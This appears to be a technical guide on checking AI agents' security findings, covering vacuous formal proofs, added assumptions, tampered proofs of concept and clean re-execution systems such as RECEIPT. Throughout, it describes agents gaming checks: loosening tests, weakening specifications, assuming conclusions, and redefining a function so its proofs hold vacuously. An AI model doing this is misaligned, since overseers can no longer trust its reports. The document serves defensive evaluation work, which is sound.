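Comparing the target with its fixed revision reveals nothing if the agent left the target alone and loosened the test for success instead. Suppose it submits this test as proof of an overflow in `read_record`, the safe function:

```c
int r = read_record(data, 100);
assert(r >= -1);
puts("overflow confirmed");
```

`read_record` returns either -1 or a byte value from 0 to 255, so the assertion holds for every input. The program therefore always prints its message, even on a clean copy of the target, and re-running the test helps only if the validator applies its own oracle.

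### Tests that cannot fail

Cloudflare gives the example of a test showing that `exec()` executes things. The test passes on untouched code because `exec()` exists to run commands, so running it against the original codebase can't expose the false confirmation. Neither can the company's script that checks whether the cited files exist and the test parses. The requirement to name an attacker and a boundary can expose it, because `exec()` is a vulnerability only if someone who shouldn't be able to run commands can pass a command to it, and the test involves no such person.

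An agent can also switch off a protection that sits outside the target. For example, it might claim that an attacker can run code through the overflow in `read_footer`, but demonstrate this with address randomisation turned off. Operating systems use randomisation to place a program's memory at unpredictable addresses, which makes an overflow harder to exploit. The overflow is real and the demonstration works, but it supports the claim about running code only if users also run the program without randomisation.

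A quick way to find a test that cannot fail is to replace the function under test with a stub that returns 0. The stub can't overflow anything, so a test that still reports an overflow wasn't measuring one. This would expose the `read_record` test above. It wouldn't expose the `exec()` test, which depends on the function and would fail against a stub. The fault there is in the claim, so someone has to read the claim to find it.

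### Proving that the overflowing function is safe

The third recurring false positive that Baxevanis lists comes from formal verification, in which a program called a verifier checks a mathematical proof that code has a stated property. Sometimes the verifier accepts the proof, but the stated property is true whatever the code does, or is weaker than the one the team meant to prove.

Logicians write a formal statement about a program as {P} C {Q}, where P is the precondition (a condition on the inputs), C is the program, and Q is the postcondition (a condition on the outcome). The statement means that if P holds when C starts, Q holds when C finishes. The verifier turns this statement into logical formulas, called proof obligations, and a solver tries to show that each one is true for every input.

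For `read_footer`, the property worth proving is that the function never writes more than 64 bytes into its 64-byte buffer. Since it writes `len` bytes, the obligation is:

```
for every len:  precondition  implies  len <= 64
```

If the precondition allows any length, the solver must prove that every length is at most 64. The proof fails, perhaps with 100 as a counterexample, and the verifier correctly does not certify the function.

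If the precondition becomes "`len` is below 64 and `len` is above 64", no number satisfies it. "A implies B" is false only when A is true and B is false, and here A is never true. The obligation therefore holds for every length, and the verifier certifies `read_footer` as safe. With the same precondition, it could also prove that the function writes no bytes, or that 1 equals 2. Such a proof, which logicians call vacuous, is valid but covers no possible call.

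A real contradiction would be harder to see. One line might require `len` to equal the footer's declared size, a second might set that size to 128, and a third, in another file, might limit `len` to 64.

The precondition "`len` is at most 64" is not contradictory, and the resulting proof can be useful because it shows that the function is safe for callers that respect the limit. But the precondition excludes the 100-byte file, so safety against that file depends on the callers. If the verifier also checks them, it must prove that each one passes at most 64 bytes. If the caller is ordinary C code that passes on whatever length a file has, the proof does not cover the attack.

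The postcondition can be the weak part instead. "Returns some integer" is true of `read_footer` because its return type is `int`. It is also true of `read_record` and of a function that always returns 0, so proving it doesn't show whether the code is safe.

Some verifiers limit the damage from a weak postcondition by checking memory accesses regardless of what it says. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts array bounds among the obligations that such languages always impose. In one of these languages, the postcondition "returns some integer" would not be enough to certify `read_footer`, because the bounds check would still fail. It would be enough if the agent wrote its proof about a simplified model in which the buffer grows to fit the data. Baxevanis notes a similar gap in formally verified code, where the proof covers a model and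 people assume that the deployed bytecode matches it. The contradictory precondition also defeats the bounds check, because the verifier assumes the same impossible condition when it checks bounds.

### Assumptions in place of proofs

Verifiers also let an author declare a fact without proving it. *TLA-Verus* (2026) describes how this works in Verus, a verifier for Rust code. One command adds any condition as an assumption, and a label on a function makes Verus accept the function's postcondition without checking its body. Verus then reports zero errors even though the proof assumes its conclusion.

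An agent working on a Rust version of `read_footer` could add an assumption just before the copy that `len` is at most 64. This has the same effect inside the function as the narrow precondition, but no caller has to prove the bound, and the precondition still appears to allow every length.

*Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) gives an example that a language model wrote. The function was supposed to decide whether every number in a list lies below a threshold. Its proof consisted of the postcondition copied into an assumption.

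A reviewer can compare the submission with the original task and reject every assumption the agent added. *TLA-Verus* does this and ignores comments, where words that would otherwise introduce an assumption are harmless. Its checks also have to cover assumptions hidden behind another name or inside a macro, which a plain text search could miss.

In the proof assistants Lean and Rocq, the reviewer can instead have the tool list what a finished theorem depends on. This list is harder to get around than a text search because it comes from the checked proof. *Growing an Agent/Prover Interface* (2026) combines it with other checks, after finding that agents sometimes try to trick the harness into reporting success. The harness confirms that the imports and the theorem's statement are unchanged and that the agent has added no axioms, unfinished proofs or further imports, since an import can hide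 a redefinition. It then recompiles the file alone in a clean directory and compares the theorem's assumptions with an allowed list.

### How often language models produce weak proofs

The available measurements concern proofs that code is correct. None of them measures how often an agent weakens a proof that a bug exists.

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, reran an existing pipeline in which a language model writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, for translation into Python. They had Claude Opus 4.7 make ten attempts at each of the 164 small programming problems in the HumanEval benchmark. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those accepted had no postcondition, so Dafny had checked properties such as termination but not whether the program did its job. Only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a postcondition that referred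 to a definition in the separate specification. That share was 2.7% and 2.3% on two other benchmarks.

These figures don't show that the model was gaming anything, since it may have copied the form of the example in the pipeline's prompt, which has no postcondition either. A postcondition can also be meaningful without referring to the separate specification, as Vempaty and colleagues acknowledge. Their result is mainly a reason not to treat a verifier's acceptance as a measure of correctness.

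The VCG pipeline rejects any component whose postconditions don't refer to the specification. On two sets of Rust problems, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5%) and 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) still failed hidden tests. Weak specifications could explain these failures, but so could errors in the translation from Dafny or in the tests.

The most direct evidence of weak specifications comes from the 1,316 programs in the second set that had passed both the verifier and the hidden tests. Vempaty and colleagues checked these programs further. One check compared the precondition with the intended one, and another turned the postcondition into runnable code to see whether it accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones. Only 535 programs (40.7%) passed every check. Since the rest had also passed the verifier and the hidden tests, most of them probably failed because of their specifications.

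In one example of the problem, a function should return the largest number in a list, but its postcondition requires only that the result be at least 0. A function that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 satisfies this postcondition, even though the correct result is 7.

*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents' proofs relied on added assumptions. It tested four model configurations on 43 software repositories translated into Lean, with 2,705 specifications to prove. Each configuration ran once with the code supplied and once with the agent writing the code as well. The grader copied only the agent's permitted edits into a fresh copy of the repository, and accepted only proofs that relied on Lean's three standard axioms or on others that the benchmark's curators had approved. It rejected 368 of the roughly 21,600 results across all eight runs, about 1.7%, because they depended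 on other axioms.

In most of these rejections, the agent had established a fact by running compiled code instead of having Lean's trusted core check each step. The claim was true in the example Ye and colleagues give. So 1.7% measures how often agents relied on something the grader didn't trust, and the share of false theorems among the rejected results may be very small.

A more troubling case, which needed no extra axiom, came up during the benchmark's development. An agent had to write and verify a shortest-path function. It defined the function as whatever answer the specification called for, then used a Lean feature to run a real algorithm in its place. The proofs were true by definition and did not cover the code that ran. That code matched the reference on 20,440 generated graphs, so comparing outputs didn't reveal the trick, and a stricter specification wouldn't have helped. The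 grader now rejects any use of that feature in code the agent writes.

Weak statements also appear in the tasks used to train and test models. *ExVerus* (2026) found that many tasks in a set of Verus programs had preconditions and postconditions that made them trivial to verify. It filtered these out by having a language model judge each task five times and taking a majority vote, which left 67 tasks. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) trained a model on Dafny tasks, some of which contained a helper function that already computed the answer. The model learned to call the helper and received full reward without writing the intended algorithm.

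### Testing the statement as well as the proof

The simplest protection against a changed statement is to write the statement before the agent starts and not let the agent edit it. Ma and colleagues extract the specification from each submitted program and require it to match the original exactly, because an agent can weaken a postcondition, narrow a precondition or drop a clause. They also count the required obligations in advance, so an agent can't shrink the task by giving itself easier things to prove.

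A capable agent can still do honest work when the statement it must prove is fixed. In *VeruSAGE-Bench*, Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues (2025) took 849 proof tasks from real Rust systems, kept the human-written specifications fixed and gave the agents a tool that checks for cheating. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 94% of the tasks. But Yang and colleagues point out that a verifier can't check whether a specification matches what its user wanted.

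People get specifications wrong too. Ye and colleagues confirmed 38 defective specifications in 9 of their 43 repositories and repaired them before the evaluation. In one repository, a specification required a function to accept the padding character `=`, while another required it to reject a range of characters that included `=`. Manual review had missed the conflict. The agent had to prove both specifications, so the conflict only made the task impossible. If a proof had taken both as assumptions, any statement would have been provable.

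Researchers in model checking, a technique that tests a property against every state a system can reach, studied vacuous results in the 1990s. A standard example is the property "every request gets a reply", which holds in a system that never receives a request. To detect this, the checker replaces part of the property with something else. If no replacement can change the verdict, that part did not affect it. *Efficient Detection of Vacuity in ACTL Formulas* (Beer, Ben-David and colleagues, 1997) is an early paper on the problem, and *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) is one of many that build on that line of work.

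For `read_footer`, a reviewer can replace the postcondition with "false" and run the verifier again. No completed run of the function can satisfy "false", so a proof that still passes must rest on a contradiction. If the proof fails, that is weaker evidence that there is no contradiction, because the solver may have run out of time before finding one. It is better to produce an input that satisfies the precondition, preferably the one an attacker would send.

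Neither test exposes a weak postcondition. To find one, the reviewer can mutate the program by deliberately introducing an error that the proof should catch. If `read_footer` is changed to copy one byte more than `len`, a proof that it stays within 64 bytes should fail when `len` is 64. The table applies these tests to four ways of certifying the function. The first, second and fourth use the postcondition "writes at most 64 bytes".

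| How the agent got its proof | Replace the postcondition with "false" | Check the 100-byte file against the precondition | Copy one byte too many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory precondition | Still passes (exposed) | File excluded (exposed) | Still passes (exposed) |
| Precondition "`len` is at most 64" | Fails, as it should | File excluded (exposed) | Fails, as it should |
| Postcondition "returns some integer", in a model where the buffer grows | Fails, as it should | File allowed | Still passes (exposed) |
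| Added assumption that `len` is at most 64 | Fails, as it should | File allowed | Fails, as it should |

The added assumption passes all three tests, so the reviewer still needs the list of assumptions. But mutation would have exposed the problem in the shortest-path case if the reviewer had changed the algorithm that ran, because the proof didn't depend on that algorithm and would have kept passing.

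A surviving mutation doesn't always mean that a check was weakened. A proof of memory safety should still pass if someone changes the function's return value, so the reviewer has to choose an error that violates the property being proved.

*SWE-Proof* (2026) has a language model search for a wrong implementation that still satisfies the specification, which can find gaps that a few hand-made mutations would miss. Almost all the released specifications passed this search, but any that failed it while the benchmark was being built had been sent back for revision, so the result doesn't show how common weak specifications are.

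### From proving correctness to proving a bug

A vacuous proof of correctness can hide a real bug, since an agent that has "proved" `read_footer` safe will probably move on to other code. A proof that a bug exists must instead show that an attacker can supply at least one input that makes the function write past its buffer. A contradictory precondition would make this impossible to prove, because no input could satisfy it. A PoC is an attempt to supply such an input, and running it on the real target tests the claim directly.

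Added assumptions are as dangerous in a proof of a bug as in a correctness proof, because anything follows from a false one. A precondition that is too narrow leaves the attack out of a correctness proof, but the risk in a proof of a bug is a precondition that is too wide, which lets in values that no attacker could supply, such as the hand-built internal value that Baxevanis describes.

The definition of failure can also be too broad, as it was in the exit-code rule that "confirmed" an overflow in `read_record`. The same fault occurs when a proof shows that code violates a property it was never meant to have. Ye and colleagues, who let agents submit machine-checked proofs that a specification was false for the reference code, found several such properties. Three specifications in one repository required an operation on two bitmasks (strings of on-off bits) to preserve the length of the first,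 but did not require the two to be equally long. Agents correctly proved that the length is not preserved when the second is shorter. Because the fault lay in the specifications, Ye and colleagues added the missing condition there and left the code unchanged.

Seventeen of the 38 defects were missing conditions of this general kind. The count covers only confirmed defects in specifications, so it doesn't measure what share of an agent's formally proved bugs are false. But a reviewer who receives such a proof should find out where the violated property came from. If the agent wrote it, the reviewer should look for the same requirement in the target's documentation or ask its maintainers.

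## Re-running a proof of concept in a clean, unmodified environment

The checks so far mostly examine evidence from a session that the agent controlled. Independent re-execution sets that evidence aside and runs the proof of concept in an environment that the agent never touched. If `read_record` doesn't overflow there, the finding fails, however convincing the agent's log was.

### The procedure

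1. Fix the revision and the build recipe before the hunt. The operator records the target's exact commit, the versions of its dependencies, the compiler flags, the configuration and the start-up command. Anthropic's *Using LLMs to secure source code*, a guide from May 2026, also recommends keeping a local copy of whatever the build needs, so that it can run without the network. The guide describes a team whose scan flagged a vulnerability only because the agent had downloaded an older version of a library than the one in production. An engineer noticed the download while reading the transcript, and the team now pins its dependencies to the production versions. A fixed recipe stops tampered confirmations that depend on a swapped library, a debug build or a changed setting. An operator who writes the recipe after the hunt may copy the agent's settings into it without noticing.

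2. Accept only a PoC and a declared failure from the agent. The agent's log, executable and working copy stay behind, so a fabricated crash report never reaches the validator. The operator also decides before the hunt which kinds of failure count. The agent then picks one of these and fills in the details:

   ```
   function:  read_footer in parser.c
   poc:       poc.bin (100 bytes)
   expected:  AddressSanitizer stack-buffer-overflow,
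              write of 100 bytes, in read_footer
   ```

This stops a weakened check, because the form has no field for "non-zero exit code". The operator should also supply the harness. If the agent has to write it, it counts as part of the PoC and deserves the same suspicion.

3. Build the target from the fixed source. The validator compiles its own executable and ignores the agent's, which defeats an edit to the source even if the agent reversed it after compiling. The source has to come from somewhere the agent can't write. The Ethereum Foundation's agents, for example, coordinate by committing their claims and results to a shared repository. That is convenient for the search, but a validator shouldn't take its reference copy from a repository that the agents can change.

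4. Start a fresh container or machine for each submission. Anthropic's guide suggests installing everything while the network is on, checking that the target works, saving a snapshot and then removing network access. Every run starts from that snapshot. A database row or settings file that the agent planted during the hunt is therefore absent, and so is anything an earlier PoC left behind.

5. Run the PoC without the agent's files, credentials or network access. With the agent's files, it could load an altered module. With an administrator's session, it could do things that the claimed attacker could not. With the network, it could fetch a different version of the target. A PoC for a server does need to reach that server, so the two can share a private network with no route outside. If the claimed attacker has an ordinary user account, the validator creates one. All of this blocks tampered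 confirmations, but only if the environment enforces it. One team in Anthropic's guide told a model that it had no network access when it did, and the model discovered that it could fetch from GitHub.

6. Read the result from outside the PoC. For a memory error, the validator looks for a sanitizer report from the target's own process. A line such as `VULNERABILITY_TRIGGERED` from the PoC counts for nothing, which stops a script from confirming itself. Attacks that don't crash anything need other evidence. Shakevsky, Villa and colleagues (2026), in *Antiproof*, describe a system that finds and validates vulnerabilities and uses a challenge-response protocol to reject hallucinated proofs. A simple challenge would be a new random string in a file that the attacker should be unable to read. The validator accepts the PoC only if it returns the string, which the agent could not have known when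 it wrote the PoC.

7. Compare the result with the declared failure. The kind of error, the function and the size of the access should match, while memory addresses and process numbers can differ. If `poc.bin` crashes some other function, the crash may be worth investigating, but it doesn't confirm this claim, and the agent has to submit a new one. This stops a weakened check that would accept any crash, including that of an overloaded server.

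8. Store the logs and hashes. *ProtoArena* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents can exploit protocol flaws spanning several components, keeps each PoC with the agent's interaction record, the harness measurements and the service logs. A case identifier links them to the verdict. Hashes of the source, the executable and the PoC let a later reader check that these are still the same files. This stops a fabrication that enters after the run, for instance when a second agent writes the report and describes a crash that the validator never saw. It also helps to meet the standard that Baxevanis sets for findings, which is that someone should be able to re-run them months later.

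For a target as small as `parser.c`, building and running take only a few lines:

```sh
# Once, on a machine the agent cannot reach
git -C src checkout --detach "$REVISION"
clang -g -O1 -fsanitize=address src/parser.c harness.c -o harness
# ...then copy the harness into validator-image

# For each submission
docker run --rm --network none --read-only --user nobody \
  -e ASAN_OPTIONS=exitcode=99 \
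  -v "$PWD/poc.bin:/poc.bin:ro" validator-image \
  timeout 60 /opt/harness /poc.bin > run.log 2>&1
echo $? > run.exit
```

On Linux, AddressSanitizer by default ends a program with exit code 1, which is also this harness's code for rejected input. The script therefore sets AddressSanitizer's exit code to 99. The validator still has to read the report in `run.log`, because the exit code doesn't identify the function that failed.

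A container shares the host's operating-system kernel, so it offers weak protection against a working exploit. Anthropic's guide describes containers as adequate for an agent that reads code, but recommends a lightweight or full virtual machine for running the target and its proofs of concept.

These lines are enough here because `poc.bin` is plain data. A PoC that is a program can repeat the tampering in the clean environment, so Lyu and colleagues require a verifier to constrain the PoC as well as isolate validation from the agent.

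### Verdicts on the four claims

The table shows what happens when an agent submits the three false claims about `read_record` and the true one about `read_footer`. The harness passes the 100-byte file to the function named in each claim.

| Claim | What the agent declares | What the clean run produces | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overflow in `read_record` (fabricated) | Sanitizer report naming `read_record` | Exit code 1, no sanitizer report | Reject |
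| Overflow in `read_record` (tampered) | Sanitizer report naming `read_record` | Exit code 1, no sanitizer report | Reject |
| Overflow in `read_record` (weakened check) | Non-zero exit code | No run, because this is not a permitted failure | Reject |
| Overflow in `read_footer` (true) | Sanitizer report naming `read_footer` | Exit code 99 and a matching sanitizer report | Accept |

If the agent resubmits the third claim with a permitted failure, the clean run produces exit code 1 and no sanitizer report, as it does for the first two. To find out whether the agent invented the crash or deleted the length check, an operator has to look at the tool-call record and the agent's working copy.

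### Three designs in use

The Ethereum Foundation, Anthropic and Cloudflare have each described a form of this procedure, and they put the emphasis in different places.

The Ethereum Foundation's security team concentrates on what the agent must write down. For `read_footer`, an agent might fill in the team's six fields like this:

```
target:      read_footer in parser.c, reached by opening a file
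invariant:   writes at most 64 bytes into its buffer
mechanism:   the length comes from the file and nothing checks it
success:     AddressSanitizer stack-buffer-overflow in read_footer
reproducer:  poc.bin and the command that runs it
dedup:       parser.c, read_footer, missing length check
```

The `target` field must name an entry point that an attacker can reach, so the agent has to state how a footer gets into the function. The `dedup` field keeps two agents from pursuing the same bug. To fill in the fields, the agent also has to make a testable claim, where it might otherwise write that the code "looks risky".

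The reproducer has to run against the real code for someone who didn't write it. This exposes a PoC that works only because of something in the agent's copy, such as a missing check or a leftover file. The rule depends on how well the two parties are separated, because a second agent that runs the reproducer in the same altered directory would see the same false crash. The single environment that Baxevanis recommends prevents much of this problem if the agents can't modify it. He doesn't publish the team's acceptance rates because he thinks they would reflect the target more than the method, so outsiders can't judge how many false findings the rule stops.

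Anthropic's guide comes with a reference pipeline, `defending-code-reference-harness`, that others can adapt. The pipeline builds the target from a recipe pinned to a specific commit. It runs agents and targets in containers isolated by gVisor, software that separates a program from the host's kernel. The agents and targets can contact only the model's interface.

The guide also recommends a separate verifier agent that starts in a fresh container, with no access to the first agent's files or conversation. It receives the codebase and either the PoC or the written finding. Anthropic recommends withholding the first agent's reasoning because a verifier that reads it may simply agree. The verifier needs the codebase to look for protections that the first agent missed, such as a caller that already checks the length.

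This verifier assumes that each finding is false, looks for reasons to reject it, and may build its own PoC rather than only replay the original. This can confirm a real bug whose original PoC was faulty, but it also makes the verdict depend partly on a model's judgement. Written findings without a PoC can go through the same stage, in which case nothing is re-executed. Operators who copy this design should record which findings were confirmed by running a PoC and which were confirmed only by reading.

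Anthropic reports in a guide that an adversarial verifier roughly halved the rate of non-exploitable findings across the teams the company worked with, and that also requiring the verifier to build a proof of concept brought false positives close to zero. The guide gives no counts, and Anthropic sells the models involved, so this is a practitioner's impression. The same guide describes a team with a 40% false positive rate whose findings were all reproducible. The false positives were bugs that the developers had dismissed because they didn't fit the project's threat model. The figures probably conflict only because the teams defined "false positive" differently. Re-execution can show that a failure occurs, but the developers may still not regard it as a vulnerability.

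Cloudflare requires every confirmed finding to include a PoC in the form of a test that runs against the unmodified codebase, and it treats a finding without a working PoC as fake. A PoC that relies on an edited `read_record` would fail, because the edit isn't in the original code. A test is also convenient for the people who receive the finding, since they can run it in a clean copy of the project.

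The rule works only if something other than the discovering agent runs the test. Cloudflare's script checks only files and syntax, so it can't show that the test passes. A separate agent then tries to disprove the finding. This agent can't file findings of its own, so it has no results to defend.

Of the 20,799 raw candidates, about 12,057 remained after validation. Those removed include duplicates and findings that Cloudflare sent elsewhere, so not all of them were false confirmations. The share rejected at the first validation fell from 40% to 11%, which Cloudflare attributes to giving its agents better background on each codebase. A more lenient validator would also lower that share, and the published figures don't rule this out.

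In practice, the rule has an intermediate category: Cloudflare marks some plausible findings "needs repro", meaning that a person must reproduce them before anyone relies on them. Agents can also request anything they lack on a shared wishlist, and the system re-runs the task once a person supplies it. By June 2026 the wishlist had received 25,472 entries, including a request for a FreeBSD virtual machine to confirm a PoC from end to end.

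### How much of the system to run

A validator can't always run the whole system and doesn't always need to. In *Finding Zero-Days with Any Model*, a post on his own website, Niels Provos (2026) distinguishes three levels: a harness around a single function, a harness that combines several components, and a full virtual machine. His workflow moves up these levels as far as each claim requires. The table applies the levels to `read_footer`.

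| Level | What runs | What a pass supports | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single function | A harness passes 100 bytes directly to `read_footer` | The function overflows on a long footer | A few lines of code and seconds per run |
| Several components | A harness loads a whole file through the real parser, which calls `read_footer` | The surrounding code lets a long footer through | A larger build, and knowledge of how the parts fit together |
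| Full virtual machine | The installed program opens the file in its usual configuration | An attacker who can supply a file can cause the failure in normal use | A system image to build and boot, and often human help |

Provos arrived at these levels after a failure. He first tested the workflow on a 27-year-old flaw in the networking code of the OpenBSD operating system. Anthropic had recently publicised the flaw, and Provos himself had added the faulty code in November 1998. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 traced the data flow and identified the bug. But its container couldn't boot an OpenBSD virtual machine, so the agent relied on reading the code and produced a report without a PoC. Under Cloudflare's rule, that finding would have counted as fake, although the bug was real.

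Provos concluded that early exploration doesn't need a full machine. He switched to Claude Opus 4.6, guided it manually, and had it write a fuzzer for the one relevant function. The fuzzer covered the range of inputs in seconds and found the trigger exactly where a 32-bit integer changes sign. The model then built a driver for the machine emulator QEMU and reliably crashed the kernel of a live OpenBSD system. Searching for the values the fuzzer had found would have been slow in a virtual machine that had to be rebooted after every crash. Because the bug was already known and Provos intervened repeatedly, the episode is better evidence for the order of the levels than for an agent's ability to work through them alone.

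Provos estimates that a whole investigation of a moderately sized codebase costs about $30 with Sonnet and $150 with Opus, but doesn't break the cost down by level. *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how agents spend their time. In 300 runs on open-source projects with the model Qwen3.8-Flash, checking candidates took 73.8% of the time, and checking one candidate took 11.1 times as long as thinking of one. On average, agents produced 32 candidates per run and began checking 24. They abandoned 63% of the checks they started. Another language model assigned the time to each activity, so the figures are approximate.

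The agent does most of that work, because it has to trace the code and construct a PoC. The validator starts with a finished PoC, so replaying it against a single function should take much less work. It therefore makes sense to replay every submission at the lowest level that can test its claim, and to use the virtual machine only for submissions that pass and whose reports claim more than a faulty function.

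The higher levels are worth the extra effort when the claim concerns an attacker. Shakevsky and colleagues similarly distinguish a proof of vulnerability, which shows a faulty component in isolation, from a proof of exploitability, which shows what an attacker can do to a deployed system. They note that the isolated proof still needs expert review, since its harness may have privileges that an attacker lacks. Their system attempts a proof of exploitability for each proof of vulnerability that passes. It produced 510 proofs of exploitability across 50 widely used systems, and the researchers selected 100 findings for manual review and disclosure. Twelve had received CVE numbers when the paper appeared. The CVEs show that some of the findings were real, but they don't give an error rate for the 510.

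A full environment takes fewer resources per submission when many submissions share it. Shakevsky and colleagues reuse one for every candidate with the same configuration and oracle, so people can review a few environments instead of every finding. This review is important because language models build the environments, and one wrong setting could affect every verdict that depends on it.

Even a full virtual machine can give misleading results if it differs from the real installation. Anthropic's guide warns that leaving out a message queue or a database can hide bugs that exist in production, while leaving out a firewall or a login gateway produces findings that production already blocks. Provos's workflow found a real bug in a media framework, but the test environment at first hid it because it had too little memory. *ProtoArena* tries to avoid such false rejections by classifying environment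 failures separately and repeating those runs.

Memory errors can also be hard to observe. A kernel crash is visible from outside the machine, but the shipped build of a program containing `read_footer` may overflow and keep running. At the highest level, the validator therefore has to run an instrumented build in an otherwise normal installation or look for some other effect of the overflow.

A PoC that passes at a low level may also not show how severe the bug is. Provos's workflow, using the open-weight model GLM 5.1, found an 18-year-old integer error in a widely used library and confirmed the class of vulnerability with a sanitizer and a harness. He then worked through the bug by hand with a stronger model to rate its severity, and showed that an attacker could control reads and writes outside the intended memory. A report should state the level at which its PoC ran, so that a maintainer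 doesn't mistake a crash in one function for a demonstrated remote attack.

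## Limiting what the submitted proof of concept can do

A PoC that is a program can bring tampered code into the clean environment. Suppose the agent submits a script as proof of the overflow in `read_record`, and the script includes its own build of the parser without the length check. The validator runs the script in a fresh container and gets a genuine sanitizer report of a 100-byte write in `read_record`. The overflow occurred in the script's build of the parser, and every file the operator supplied is unmodified.

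A validator that reads sanitizer reports only from its own copy of the target would reject this script. But if the script can write to the target's files or settings, or to the validator's log, it can interfere with that copy too. The operator therefore has to decide what form a PoC may take and what it may access.

### PoC formats and the bugs they can express

| Format, from least to most powerful | Bugs it can express | What a false proof could still rely on |
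|---|---|---|
| File of bytes | Failures that a single input causes, such as overflows in a parser | A faulty harness, or an entry point no attacker can reach |
| Fixed list of HTTP requests | Attacks on a server in which the attacker knows every request in advance | An administrator's password or session inside a request |
| Script that can only send network requests | Attacks in which a later request depends on an earlier reply | The same, and any internal service the script can reach |
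| Unrestricted script or program | Almost any bug, including those in libraries that only other code can call | Changes to the target or its data, or a private copy of the vulnerable code |

`poc.bin` is a file of bytes. Only the harness and the target interpret it, so if a clean build crashes, the fault lies in one of them. (An interpreter is an exception, because a file of bytes is a program to it, and a file that makes it delete something may show only that the interpreter works.)

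An agent can have wide powers during the search and still submit a simple proof of concept. In *Program Analysis Guided LLM Agent for Proof-of-Concept Generation* (2026), the agent writes and runs code, but its task is to craft an input that crashes the program.

A file of bytes can't express an attack by one website user on another, but a list of HTTP requests can, provided the attack doesn't depend on values the server generates during the run. In the Docmost flaw described earlier, the attacker had to upload a harmless file and read the storage identifier in the reply before building the final address, so nobody could write that identifier into a list beforehand. A validator could handle many such attacks without accepting a program by allowing placeholders that copy values from earlier replies. Lyu and colleagues instead let the attacker's half of a PoC be an ordinary script and restricted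 what the script can reach.

### How RECEIPT replays an attack

Their validator, RECEIPT, runs two instances of each web application in separate containers. The agent explores one of them with a shell, the source code, a browser and the passwords of all the test accounts. It can't touch the other instance, which exists only for verification. The agent's sole channel to it is a form with three fields. A submission for an imaginary discussion site might look like this:

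```
attacker script:  logs in as the attacker and posts a comment
                  that contains the test payload
victim URL:       /comments
victim actions:   scroll  #newest
                  click   #newest .show-more
```

RECEIPT then does the following:

1. It takes a fresh verification instance. Anything the attack needs in the database must get there through the attacker script's HTTP requests during the replay.
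2. It gives every configured account with more privileges than the attacker a new password. An administrator's password that the agent saw while exploring no longer works.
3. It generates a random token for this one attempt and passes it to the attacker script.
4. It runs the attacker script in a third container, on a private network with the verification instance. The script may contain any code, but it has no shell, database or file access to the application.
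5. It opens a browser session as the victim, removes any login details from the submitted URL, and adds a special function to the page before the page loads.
6. It visits the URL and performs the victim's actions. Each action is a verb such as click, fill, select, scroll or wait, combined with a selector that identifies an element on the page.
7. It accepts the finding only if a script in the victim's page calls the special function with the token. Otherwise it rejects the submission and tells the agent why.

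The attacker and the victim get different formats to match what each could do in a real attack. A real attacker can run any program on their own computer, so an unrestricted script is realistic as long as it stays outside the server. The victim is an ordinary user who clicks and types. If the victim's half could contain code, the agent could put its payload straight into the browser that RECEIPT monitors.

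Each safeguard blocks one of the ways in which the agent had fooled the bare browser check, or the older mistake of treating returned text as proof that a script ran:

| Part of RECEIPT | What it blocks |
|---|---|
| Fresh verification instance | Contamination of the data or source code during exploration |
| Attacker script without a shell, database or file access | The same contamination repeated during the replay |
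| Fixed vocabulary of victim actions | Self-injection into the monitored browser |
| Roles, new passwords and a cleaned URL | Attacks by or on the wrong user |
| Token that a script in the page must return | Attack text that appears in a page but never runs |

The token also rules out scripts left over from earlier tests, because they couldn't contain the current value. And it shows that the attacker controls much of what the injected script does, since the script must call a particular function with a particular value.

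RECEIPT checks the attacker's starting rights but lets them change during the replay. If the attacker script gains administrator rights through a genuine flaw, the finding can still pass. The same rule covers features that let trusted users write HTML. A script that runs through such a feature counts only if the declared attacker can reach it, for example because the application doesn't check permissions.

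### RECEIPT's results and the bugs it may exclude

Lyu and colleagues evaluated RECEIPT on 95 web-application targets. Fifty were the current releases already discussed. These produced 30 confirmed findings, of which 24 were new and six were known but not yet fixed. At $20 per application, the model cost at most about $33 per confirmed finding.

The remaining 45 targets were older versions with a known XSS flaw. To keep the agent from looking up the answer, the researchers chose flaws disclosed after the model's training cutoff, removed later version history and advisory text, and blocked the external network. The agent found the known flaw in 16 of the 45 targets (36%), found only a different real flaw in six, and had no confirmed finding in the other 23. The researchers found no false positives in either group, although samples of this size can't show that the error rate is zero.

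A validator could achieve the same record by rejecting real bugs too. In the smaller test on 27 applications, the number of real findings never fell as the researchers added safeguards, which is some reassurance. But Lyu and colleagues don't list which bugs each configuration confirmed, so a safeguard could have excluded a real bug while new findings kept the total from falling.

The misses on known flaws are harder to interpret. Lyu and colleagues attribute them to the agent's exploration. In some cases the agent didn't find the vulnerable code, and in others it found a plausible flaw but couldn't build a PoC that RECEIPT accepted. The second group could include real attacks that the format can't express, but the paper doesn't count them separately. Translating the public exploit for each missed flaw into RECEIPT's three fields and replaying it could show whether it does.

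Some exclusions follow from the design:

- *Other people's data.* The attacker script must create whatever the attack needs. A flaw that appears only after an administrator has set up a shared project will fail unless the operator includes such a project in the starting snapshot.
- *Attacker-run servers.* The script acts as an HTTP client. An attack that begins on the attacker's own website, or with a feed that the application downloads from the attacker, may have no place in the form.
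- *Login parameters.* RECEIPT strips session and access tokens from the victim's URL, so it would probably reject a page that unsafely prints one of those parameters.
- *Other browsers.* The prototype needs headless Chromium with its debugging interface. It can't test browsers embedded in mobile apps, or targets with debugging disabled.

Lyu and colleagues note that false claims can also get through when a role is wrongly assigned or when the starting snapshot contains something a clean installation would not. The private network needs care too. If the application's container exposes an internal service there, a script with no shell could still reach that service, even though outsiders can't.

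In the slides for *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt recommends exposing only the ports a target needs, because models are good at exploiting the others. He also recommends changing default passwords. His team at XBOW, a company that builds AI agents for penetration testing, tested web applications from public container images and got many "solves" in which the agent had just logged in as the administrator with the default password.

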